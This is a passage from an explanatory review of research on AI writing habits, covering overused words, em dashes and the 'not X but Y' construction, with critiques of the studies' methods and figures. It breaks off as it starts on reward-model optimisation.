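Juzek and Ward's first paper contains the only direct check. They looked up the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it sounds, because most of the samples have only about a million words each, and "delves" occurred less than once per million words in most of the older text they examined. Writers in a country could use the word several times as often as British writers do, and that country's sample might still contain only one or two examples.

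Other explanations fit the same facts. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have sped up an ordinary change between generations. The job itself could also be the cause, because a rater who has to judge an unfamiliar text quickly may take "intricate" as a sign of quality, wherever that rater grew up. Juzek and Ward leave the question open. Showing the same pairs to raters of different ages and countries, with and without time pressure, would help answer it.

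### From words to grammar

Post-training also changes grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured 66 linguistic features in the continuations of human texts described earlier. The continuations came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

The tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" has two. The tuned models also turned verbs and adjectives into nouns 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates on both features. The 70-billion-parameter models showed largely the same patterns as the 8-billion ones.

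Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The larger tuned Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often. The smaller Llama base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because one text repeated the name 308 times, which is a malfunction rather than a writing style.

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces these habits. They use "instruction tuning" to mean everything that separates the two versions of Llama, so their result, like Juzek and Ward's, points to post-training as a whole. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* is consistent with this, finding that a Llama 3.1 base model came closest overall to human style in English.

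*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how instruction tuning and human feedback affect the variety of a model's grammar. Boggia extends the human-feedback explanation to contrast by negation but calls this an inference, because the evidence concerns single words. Testing reward models on whole constructions is a more direct check.

### A study that found no effect

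Mahapatra (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, which covers 17 models and 24 features, including headings, lists, punctuation marks and phrases such as "delve into". According to the abstract, the models' departures from human text "do not worsen under RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

That claim rests on four pairs of models. For each model, Mahapatra divided the rate of every feature by its rate in a large sample of training text, then averaged the ratios:

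| Model | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose thirteenfold. None of the changes is statistically significant, but the ratios vary so much between features that the test could hardly have detected anything. Headings, which the tuned OLMo used about 2,100 times as often as the training text, account for more than four fifths of its average.

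The pairs have other problems. Only the two Llama models were trained with human feedback as well as instruction tuning, according to Mahapatra, and their ratios moved in opposite directions. The Mistral pair mixes versions, with a version 0.3 base model and a version 0.2 tuned model.

Reinhart and colleagues compared each continuation with its human counterpart, while Mahapatra asked for essays on topics such as remote work and compared them with training text of every kind. An essay is more likely than a random web document to contain "in conclusion", whoever writes it, so Mahapatra's ratios don't measure overuse relative to human essays. The two sets of measurements therefore don't conflict, and most of Mahapatra's pairs show a difference in the same direction as Reinhart's. Reinhart's results do conflict with Mahapatra's conclusion that post-training has no effect, but the evidence from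 the four pairs is too weak to support that conclusion.

Mahapatra instead blames the way models generate text. Prompts tend to call for formal explanation, and a model that has started a list tends to continue it. But Pythia 410M, a small base model, generates text in the same way and had an average ratio of only 1.13. This test is imperfect because Pythia is much smaller than the other models and the baseline was its own training data.

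Mahapatra also pretrained four models of Pythia's size, three of them with a penalty for overconfident predictions. The strongest penalty moved the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.78, closer to the ideal of 1. It also made the model far worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 48 to 787. The average also obscures both overuse and underuse, since this model used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the baseline and never used an ellipsis.

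In the study, the model that overused "delve into" the most was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 178 times the baseline rate. The phrase is so rare in the baseline that the exact ratio means little, but raters' preferences can't directly explain the overuse, because base models aren't trained on them. The overuse may come from web training data, which by then contained a good deal of ChatGPT's writing. Pythia, whose training data dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, shows no such general excess. If newer base models learn "delve" from older assistants, comparing a base model with its tuned version will underestimate the effect of post-training on how often the word appears.

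## The em dash: an explanation from Markdown and a near-complete removal

Researchers have traced "delve" to post-training, but not to any particular step of it. The proposed explanation for the em dash is more specific. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces the dash to Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses hash signs for headings, asterisks for bold text and hyphens for list items. Chat assistants often format their answers in Markdown even when nobody asks them to, and Freeburg argues that this habit and the overuse of dashes have the same source.

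### From Markdown to the dash in five steps

Freeburg's account runs as follows:

1. Language models learn from a great deal of Markdown. Programmers use it for documentation on GitHub, people write posts in it on Stack Overflow and Reddit, and large training collections draw on such sites.
2. Models learn from this text that a dash marks a boundary. In Markdown, a row of three hyphens separates sections and a single hyphen starts a list item.
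3. The em dash has no function in Markdown, but it resembles these marks and is also ordinary punctuation. A model that has to write plain prose drops its headings and lists, but it can still mark a boundary with an em dash.
4. Post-training amplifies the habit, because raters prefer prose that looks precise and well organised.
5. The training text and the raters therefore explain different things. The text explains why models had a tendency to use dashes, and the raters' preferences explain why it grew.

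The causal chain has only four links, because the fifth step is an argument that the other four fit together. Freeburg's experiments provide evidence about the third and fourth. The first is plausible, but developers don't publish how much of their training text is Markdown. Stack Overflow also converts posts to HTML for display, so text collected from its pages may contain little of the original Markdown. The second is conjecture. Models tend to use headings and lists, but they could learn to do so without changing how they punctuate sentences.

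### Asking for prose without Markdown

Freeburg asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set of essays without restrictions and another under an instruction to use "flowing prose paragraphs only", with no headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Developer | Model | No restriction | Markdown forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
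| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
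| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed all Markdown from every model's essays except Haiku 3.5's, which kept a little. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their em dashes, while Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer.

For a human baseline, Freeburg counted dashes in eight published essays and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used them about 3.3 times as often, and Opus 4.6 used them 2.8 times as often. But the rates in the human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one person used dashes more often than any of the models did.

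GPT-4.1 behaved as the third step predicts. However, an instruction to avoid headings doesn't rule out em dashes, commas or semicolons, and nobody would expect the commas or semicolons to disappear. Freeburg says that semicolons don't persist under the instruction in the same way, but the experiment counted only em dashes and formatting.

The account fits the Claude models less well, because they almost stopped using em dashes under an instruction that didn't mention them. This suggests that dashes and Markdown are connected in Claude, but it contradicts the idea that the dash survives because the instruction doesn't cover it. The request for "flowing" prose may also have discouraged interruptions of any kind. Freeburg attributes the difference between the companies to post-training, and concedes that this makes the account hard to falsify, because a high rate can be explained as a tendency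 that post-training amplified and a low rate as one that it suppressed.

The unrestricted essays provide some better evidence for a connection. Models that used more Markdown also tended to use more dashes, and Freeburg's figures give a correlation of about 0.57 across the 12 models. However, the sample is small, and models from the same company are likely to resemble one another. Opus 4.6 is also a clear exception, with nine dashes but less than one item of Markdown per 1,000 words.

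In a second experiment, Freeburg told four models not to use em dashes. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 8.66 per 1,000 words to 1.57, and GPT-4.1's fell from 11.51 to 3.86, which is still above the human average. When Freeburg asked for essays of 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 em dashes per 1,000 words despite the ban.

Freeburg concludes that a "structural impulse" overrides the instruction in these models, but they may be worse at obeying instructions about what to avoid. Banning another common mark, such as the semicolon, would help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4.1 ignored that ban just as often, its continued use of em dashes would not be evidence for the Markdown explanation.

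### A base model that uses few dashes

Freeburg compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the tendency exists before post-training. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. The tuned model used none in 9,241 words. It also used fewer Markdown items, 5 compared to the base model's 28.

A base model could produce the four dashes that Freeburg takes as evidence of a latent tendency just by imitating ordinary web text, without having learned anything special from Markdown. Their rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is close to the 0.58 that Pew Research Center found on the web in early 2023, and only about a seventh of the rate in the human essays.

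In this pair, post-training also reduced the use of dashes, contrary to the fourth step. The evidence for amplification comes from the differences between companies. If they all train on similar text, as Freeburg assumes, something later must explain why GPT-4.1 uses ten dashes per 1,000 words and Llama uses none. Post-training is the most likely cause, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training text to rule out differences in it.

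The missing experiment is a comparison of the base and tuned versions of a model that overuses the dash. Freeburg says this isn't possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have not released base models, but he is wrong about DeepSeek, which released the base and chat versions of V3 together in December 2024. V3 is far larger than Llama 3.1 8B and expensive to run, but a researcher with enough computing power could do the comparison now.

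### The dash in medical preprints

The date when em dashes began to spread is another clue to their origin. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, looked for them in medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review. PubMed, the source for the studies of "delve", was unsuitable because it replaces most typographic punctuation with simpler characters. Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance and checked the Discussion sections of 69,632 preprints for at least one em dash.

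The share of the sections with an em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards. The yearly share was still between 4.0% and 4.6% from 2020 through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026.

Czuma also ran tests that could have undermined the result. Czuma split the pre-ChatGPT preprints at June 2021 and found almost no change between the two halves, so the dash was not already becoming more common. In the Acknowledgments, where authors have less reason to use a model, the share also doubled, from 0.22% to 0.46%. Czuma treats this rise of 0.24 percentage points as practically no effect, but the doubling makes the test less reassuring.

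In 2025, 32.1% of preprints whose authors declared AI use had a dash in the Discussion section, compared with 19.9% of those with no declaration. This fits the view that models are adding dashes to scientific papers, although Czuma stresses that the study can't prove it. Most of the preprints with declared AI use had no dash there, so a dash is a poor way to tell whether any single paper was written with AI.

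Czuma suggests that the rise in em dashes came late because researchers adopted AI tools gradually and the tools improved. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. "Delves" had already become far more common in PubMed abstracts by early 2024, so researchers must have been using ChatGPT in 2023, yet dashes didn't increase that year. The models available in 2023 probably added few dashes, and later models overused them.

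This timing is hard to explain by Markdown alone. Freeburg cites The Pile, a training collection from 2020, for its text from GitHub and Stack Exchange. If such text were enough to produce the habit, the first version of ChatGPT should have had it. A change in post-training or in the choice of training text between 2023 and 2025 must have contributed.

### Edited prose, old books and prestige

Czuma mentions heavily edited professional prose as a possible source. Freeburg's essays and Pew's web sample indicate that writers for magazines and publishing houses use the em dash more than most people do online. A developer who gave such prose more weight in training would raise a model's rate. But imitation alone should bring the rate to about 3, and GPT-4.1 used more than 10, so this explanation requires an amplifying step as much as the Markdown one does.

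Another possible explanation, which Freeburg credits to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, is training on digitised books from the 19th century, when em dash use peaked. This could explain the timing if developers added many old books to their training text after the first version of ChatGPT. Old books could also account for a higher rate of em dashes than modern edited prose could. They don't explain why the rates of two models from the same company, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, differ by a factor of two and a half, unless their training text also differed.

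A third possibility is that raters reward the dash because they associate it with educated writing. This explanation requires nothing unusual in the training text. Researchers could test it by giving a reward model pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use dashes or commas, then comparing the scores. Freeburg's experiments did not include reward models, so the preference that the fourth step depends on remains an assumption.

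These explanations can all be partly true, but their predictions sometimes differ. A base model trained on old books and very little Markdown should use few em dashes if Freeburg is right, and many if the books are responsible. Freeburg proposes a similar experiment but says that suitable training datasets aren't yet available.

### From obeying an instruction to dropping the dash by default

Users had long complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they told it to stop. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on X that ChatGPT would now comply if they put the request in their custom instructions, the preferences that apply to every conversation. The announcement covered only following instructions, so users who gave no such instruction could still expect em dashes.

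Freeburg's measurements from February and March 2026 are consistent with the announcement. When told to avoid em dashes, GPT-5.4 used none, while the older GPT-4.1 still used several per 1,000 words. This confirms the announcement only indirectly, because Freeburg put the request in the prompt and did not test ChatGPT's custom instructions. Without the request, GPT-5.4 used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, less than half the human average.

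Anthropic's models changed later. Opus 4.6 still used about nine em dashes per 1,000 words in Freeburg's unrestricted essays. Franzen reports that by the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using them by default.

### Fewer dashes without more natural answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Artificial Analysis compared it with Fable 5.1 on AA-PersonalityBench, a benchmark of models' default styles. The models answer its 900 prompts without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers often place before a conversation.

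The benchmark rates each answer style on many traits, such as directness, and groups the traits into eight indexes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page on the previous model, every trait has an Elo rating, a type of score developed for chess to rate players from the results of their games. The firm expresses each rating as a distance from the average model, averages these distances within an index, and ranks the models from 1 to 100. If many models have similar scores, a small change in style can cause a large fall in rank.

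爱范儿 reports that em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers with Fable 5.2. The model's shorter answers explain little of this fall, because at the old rate per word they would still have contained about 3.6 em dashes each.

Fable 5.2's estimated chance of winning a comparison for natural expression was only 25%, which suggests that the dashes were not the main thing that made Fable 5.1 sound unnatural. The result doesn't show that removing them did any harm, because too much else changed at the same time. Fable 5.2 rose from the 36th to the 86th percentile for putting the answer first and from the 60th to the 86th for directness, but fell from the 96th to the 47th for richness of information. Short, direct answers may be more useful and still sound less like a person talking.

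A cleaner test would replace the dashes in Fable 5.1's answers with commas, colons or full stops, without changing the words. Judges could then compare each edited answer with its original. If they had no preference, the dash would mainly be a sign by which readers recognise machine prose, with little effect on how natural the prose sounds. A third version, with dashes at the human rate, would also be worth including, because a model that never uses dashes departs from human practice too.

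### What the developers have disclosed

Neither company has explained how it reduced the dashes. Altman announced the new behaviour in November 2025 without giving the method. Freeburg cites an earlier post by Altman as an acknowledgement that OpenAI had adjusted the frequency of dashes to suit users, and in one passage describes the adjustment as a deliberate increase. If that is correct, at least part of ChatGPT's overuse was a choice, though it would still be unclear from the post which stage of training OpenAI changed.

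Anthropic has disclosed even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes its statement that testers found the new models "communicate more clearly" than earlier ones. 爱范儿 notes that the company has not said which change in training caused the fall in dashes. Anthropic could have removed dashes from the example answers or penalised them in the reward, or the fall could be a side effect of training for shorter, more direct answers.

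The measurements make two other methods unlikely. Artificial Analysis tested the models without a system prompt, so an instruction in Anthropic's chat app can't explain the result. A ban on the character during generation would have left no dashes, but Fable 5.2 still uses one occasionally. Training that made the dash very improbable fits both facts better.

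## "Not X but Y": how often models use it and when it is needed

"Not X but Y" is harder to remove from a model's writing than the em dash, which developers can nearly always replace with a comma, colon or full stop with little loss. When a reader believes X, "not X but Y" may be the clearest way to correct the mistake, so a high count isn't by itself evidence of a fault. Three studies from 2026 measured how often the construction occurs, and two also tried to separate good uses from bad ones.

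### Forms of the construction

Suppose a train was late because of a storm. A writer could reject another explanation in several ways:

- "The cause was not a strike but a storm."
- "The cause was a storm, not a strike."
- "The cause was a storm rather than a strike."
- "It wasn't a strike. It was a storm."
- "A strike? No. A storm."

"Instead of" and "as opposed to" work like "rather than". "Not only a strike but also a storm" is also a variant, although the strike remains part of the explanation.

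The "not X but Y" family has several names. Silvennoinen's *Not only apples but also oranges*, a study of how its use varies between kinds of English, calls it "contrastive negation". Pew Research Center and the Cybernetic Forests newsletter article *It's Not Just X. It's Y* call it "negative parallelism". The newsletter article recommends the construction for challenging a reader's assumptions.

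Boggia calls the pattern by its classical name, *epanorthosis*, Greek for "a further straightening". In 1827 the French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier defined it as going back over one's words to strengthen, soften or retract them. The Roman teacher Quintilian had noticed that apparent second thoughts make a speech sound unprepared, so a judge is less likely to suspect calculation. When Cicero corrects "this man lives", he revises something he has just said and meant. By contrast, in Boggia's modern example, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", the writer brings up the modest description only to reject it, even though the product is a course.

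### The same form with and without a reason

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) discusses two Chinese answers that show the difference. One is a victory speech by a swimmer who has struggled with injuries for years. The swimmer remembers "not the moment I touched the wall" but every morning of the past few years. Listeners would expect a new champion to think of the finish, and the injuries explain why this swimmer thinks of the mornings.

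According to the other answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, he holds the title because of more than twenty years of effort, "not because he finally won". Nobody in the conversation had suggested that the title was only a matter of winning, and the denial is also wrong, because a player gets the title by winning the final.

The annotation instructions for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) include a similar pair in English. In the first example, taken from a real paper, researchers explain that they use the largest hardware configuration rather than adding all the configurations together. A reader could easily have assumed the sum, so the contrast prevents a mistake. The second example describes an invented method that produces "accurate, reliable results rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones". The last five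 words add nothing, since no researcher wants inaccurate results.

The empty form is common in business writing. *Slanguage* (Gonzales, 2026) gives examples from LinkedIn such as "This isn't a job, it's a calling", though an employer who writes this is still offering a job.

### Rates in seven genres

Boggia compared human texts in seven genres with texts by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The prompts asked for a text in each genre and didn't mention correction or rhetoric. A program divided the texts into windows of a few hundred words and counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the same contrast spread over two sentences.

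Boggia's *Epanorthosis Index*, $\text{EI}_g$, is the overuse ratio for this family within a single genre $g$. The table gives the rates per 10,000 words. The p-values are how often random shuffling in Boggia's test produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

| Genre | People | Claude models | Index | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
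| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The models overused the construction most clearly in speeches. The two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, had rates of 37 and 46, while Haiku's rate was 15, about the same as the human speakers'. The models used neutral connectives in speeches at only a fifth of the human rate, so the overuse wasn't part of a general increase in linking words.

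The models used the construction much less than people did in informal answers. The human answers came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where writers often qualify and correct what they say.

Boggia also proposes a single number for how far a model is from human rates across all genres, the average of $|\log \text{EI}_g|$. Taking the absolute value stops overuse in one genre from cancelling underuse in another. With natural logarithms, the rates in the table give an average of about 0.66, so the models' rates typically differed from the human rate by a factor of about 1.9.

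None of these gaps is firmly established. A strict correction for testing seven genres lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, and neither the gap in speeches nor the one in informal answers meets it. The samples are also very small. If each window has 350 words, the result for speeches would depend on about 20 uses by the models and 10 by people, and the models' rate in informal answers would depend on a single use. The human speakers include Jefferson and Lincoln, so part of the gap in speeches could reflect changes in public speaking since their time.

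### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues studied far more text. They are natural language processing (NLP) researchers who had noticed the construction in papers they were reviewing. They compared 4,744 papers published through the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2019 with 1,821 papers from 2026 in the same style. The 2019 papers predate widespread writing with language models, while many of the 2026 authors probably used one.

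The table gives the rate of each form per 1,000 words. Simple text searches return some false matches, so the researchers had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check 50 matches of each form from each year. The last two columns show how many were genuine.

| Form | 2019 rate | 2026 rate | 2026 rate ÷ 2019 rate | Genuine, 2019 | Genuine, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rather than" | 0.134 | 0.993 | 7.4 | 100% | 100% |
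| "Y, not X" | 0.049 | 0.201 | 4.1 | 38% | 94% |
| "not only X but Y" | 0.079 | 0.119 | 1.5 | 100% | 98% |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 | 1.3 | 58% | 84% |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0.6 | 100% | 98% |
| "as opposed to" | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |

"Rather than" became about seven times as common. Some writers may have switched to it from "instead of" or "as opposed to", but those two forms together fell by less than a tenth of the amount that "rather than" rose. The best-known form, "not X but Y", rose only modestly.

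The average paper used "rather than" 0.65 times in 2019 and eight times in 2026. No 2019 paper had more than 12 uses, while one 2026 paper had 69, or about one every 170 words.

To see what models do on their own, the researchers gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked for complete papers. The original papers used "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it 0.08 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times, which is 18 times the human rate. In a smaller test, three Claude models used it 0.72 to 0.89 times, compared with 0.07 in the originals. The habit therefore seems recent and not limited to one company. Model assistance is a likely cause of the phrase's rise in published papers, although these rates can't show how much of the rise came from people who had picked up the phrase themselves.

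Counting only one form of the pattern can hide an increase in another. GPT-4o wrote a critical review of each paper, and the model that had written the paper then revised it. After revision, GPT-6 Sol's rate of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84, but its rate of "Y, not X" rose from 1.23 to 1.77, so the two forms together became more common.

### Which uses annoy readers

Two of the researchers, both experienced reviewers, read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in context and marked those that annoyed them. They didn't know which papers the passages came from. The first marked 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses. The second marked none from 2019 and 8.3% from 2026.

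The two annotators were rarely annoyed by the same uses. The first was annoyed by 91 and the second by 66, but only 19 annoyed both. Chance alone would have produced about six, so their tastes overlapped only a little. Some of the disagreement came from inconsistent labeling. When 80 uses were shown again, the first annotator gave the same label to 76% of them and the second to 84%.

Even so, a small rate per use becomes a large rate per paper. If each use has a probability $p$ of annoying a reader, a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

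$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The median 2026 paper has six uses. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first annotator, the probability that at least one of the six does is $1 - 0.885^6$, or about 52%. Applying the formula to all the papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers would annoy the first annotator at least once, and 42% would annoy the second. For 2019, the estimates are about 1% or less.

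The uses that annoyed annotators tended to praise one alternative and disparage the other. GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably each passage presented each alternative, from −2 to +2. In the 2026 uses that annoyed the first annotator, the asserted alternative scored 2.2 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.9 points in the uses that didn't annoy them. With the second annotator's labels, the differences were 1.6 and 0.9 points.

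The annotators were also annoyed by disavowals, in which authors decline a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a second set of about 400 uses, the first annotator disliked 52% of the disavowals and 9% of the other uses, and the second disliked 21% and 5%. None of the set's 40 uses from 2019 papers were disavowals, compared with 11% of those from 2026.

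The researchers also suspected that annoying uses reject straw men, positions that no competent person holds. They found some support for this, but when four people each looked for straw men in the same 151 passages, their counts ranged from 7 to 42, so the category is too subjective to rely on heavily.

Both annotators expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. Hiding the source helped, but a passage about AI agents is obviously not from 2019, so the annotators could often have guessed its age. There were also only two annotators. These problems probably don't explain all of the large difference between the years, but the exact percentages may not apply to other people.

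The construction also affects how readers judge authorship. Two other researchers, who hadn't labelled the 1,000 uses, guessed whether short passages came from a person or a model. One suspected a model in 41% of the 2019 passages that contained "rather than" and 21% of those with no contrast by negation. The other did so in 24% and 11%. Nearly all of these suspicions must have been wrong, since the papers date from 2019.

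### Six questions about one sentence

How annoying "not X but Y" is depends on the reader. Peng and colleagues asked whether the context calls for the correction the pattern makes. They studied the Mandarin form, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in 5,285 answers by five commercial models to Chinese prompts. They compared these with human text such as medical advice from online communities, exam answers and student essays.

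People used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. The models' rates were 2.4 for GLM, 3.4 for Gemini, 4.6 for GPT, 6.8 for Qwen and 8.7 for DeepSeek, which is 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. The human rate comes from only 38 uses, so it could easily be a third too high or too low. That would change the ratios but leave every model above the human rate. The people and the models also answered different prompts. The search program counted more variants in the human text than in the models' answers, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

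To judge individual uses, the researchers built a decision tree from linguistic theory. One of their examples is "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", which means that the computer is waiting for its disk and not for its processor. Suppose a user has installed a faster processor, the program is still slow, and the disk really is the problem. The tree asks six questions in order:

1. Is the correction false or contradictory? No, the disk is the bottleneck.
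2. Does it attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it? No, the user evidently suspected the processor.
3. Does it confuse the reader or change the subject without good reason? No.
4. Does it reject one thing and put a real alternative in its place? Yes, since a processor and a disk can both slow a program down.
5. Does anything outside the sentence give a reason to reject X? Yes, the upgrade didn't help.
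6. Does the correction settle something that is still open? Yes, the user doesn't yet know the cause.

A use is *defective* if the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, and *optional*, meaning correct but unneeded, if the answer to any of the last three is no. For this use, the first three answers are no and the last three are yes, so it is *substantive*.

The same sentence can fail in another conversation. If the user had said only that the program was slow, the processor would not have come up, and the sentence would fail the fifth question. If the answer had already ruled out the processor two paragraphs earlier, the sentence would fail the sixth. If the processor were the real bottleneck, it would fail the first. A search for "not X, but Y" would count one use in every case.

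### How many uses were unneeded

Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied the tree to 307 uses in the models' answers, and people then reviewed the labels. OpenAI's Codex applied it to the 33 human uses left after the researchers removed quotations and similar cases.

| Result | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional: nothing in the context brought up X | 24.1% | 12.1% |
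| Optional: the correction settled nothing new | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Optional: X and Y were not real alternatives | 0.7% | 0% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The models' most common fault was using the pattern to correct something that didn't need correcting. These optional uses made up 52.8% of the models' 307 uses, compared with 33.3% of the human uses. Only four of the models' uses were defective.

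The two main kinds of optional use also tended to appear in different places. Substantive uses typically came about a third of the way through an answer, uses that rejected something nobody had brought up came just past the middle, and uses that settled nothing new came 86% of the way through. About a third of the last group followed a phrase that introduces a summary. In those cases the model had probably already made its point and was repeating it as a contrast.

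The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the percentages. It includes only 33 human uses, so the true human share of optional uses could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. A different program labelled the human uses, and nobody reviewed its labels. Two people with linguistics training independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on the main category in 77, compared with about half if they had labelled at random in the same proportions.

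By a rough calculation, optional uses explain only part of the models' overuse. Multiplying the rate of the construction in human text by the share of each type gives about 0.6 substantive and 0.3 optional uses per 10,000 characters. Assuming each model has the same shares as the models combined, GLM had about 1.1 substantive and 1.3 optional uses, and DeepSeek had 4.0 and 4.6. The models' rate of optional uses was therefore roughly 4 to 15 times the human rate, and their rate of substantive uses was roughly 2 to 7 times the human rate. On these figures, the models would still use the construction more than people do if they dropped every optional use.

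One possible reason is that the prompts called for more corrections than the human texts did. Another is that a use can pass all six questions even when a plain statement would have worked as well. For example, the user with the slow program would have learned nearly as much from "The bottleneck is disk I/O".

### What a count can and cannot show

These results make raw counts hard to interpret. For example, *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that the financial magazine Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents in 2025. Some of those companies may have been correcting a real misunderstanding among investors, but the count doesn't distinguish them from companies that were selling a "movement". Without a human baseline, it also doesn't show overuse.

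Search programs also make more mistakes on human text than on model text. "The hotel was not cheap, but the food was good" contains "not" and "but" in the right order, yet the second half doesn't correct the first. Boggia tested an Italian version of the program against 206 short passages that two people had labelled. Of its matches, 82% were genuine in model text but only 17% in human text, because people often used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The program also missed about half of the genuine cases, and it did worst on transcribed speech, where people correct themselves with words such as *cioè* ("that is").

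False matches in the human text inflate the baseline and hide overuse. If the English program had the same error rates, the models would have about 27 genuine uses per 10,000 words in speeches and people would have 2.5. The index would rise from 2.2 to about 11. In informal answers, the models would have 1.1 genuine uses and people 1.4, so most of the apparent underuse would disappear. These corrections are speculative, because the error rates come from another language and only 26 passages of model text. But they show that false matches alone could change Boggia's main results.

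False matches are also a problem in the research papers. Only 38% of the matches for "Y, not X" in the 2019 papers were genuine, partly because the program was reading text extracted from PDFs, compared with 94% in 2026. The raw rate rose fourfold, and the rate corrected for false matches rose about tenfold. Counts of "rather than" are more reliable, since all the matches that GPT-6 Sol checked from both years were genuine.

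A useful measurement would therefore check a sample of matches from both human and model text, correct the two rates, and then judge the genuine uses in context. This still wouldn't show whether readers mind the uses that the tree classifies as optional. Peng and colleagues didn't ask readers, and Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't test whether each use was needed. Applying the tree to the 1,000 labelled uses of "rather than" would show how often the two judgements agree.

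## "Not X but Y": what preference data and reward models favour

Two October 2026 papers counted contrast by negation and looked for its source in training. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied the English forms in research papers, and Peng and colleagues studied *bushi X, ershi Y* in Mandarin answers. Both tested whether raters and reward models prefer text that contains the construction, and whether it becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next. Even a slight preference could matter, because preference optimisation can amplify it.

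### How a small bonus becomes a habit

A developer who trains an assistant against a reward model wants high scores, but doesn't want the assistant to drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual solution is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \,\right]$$

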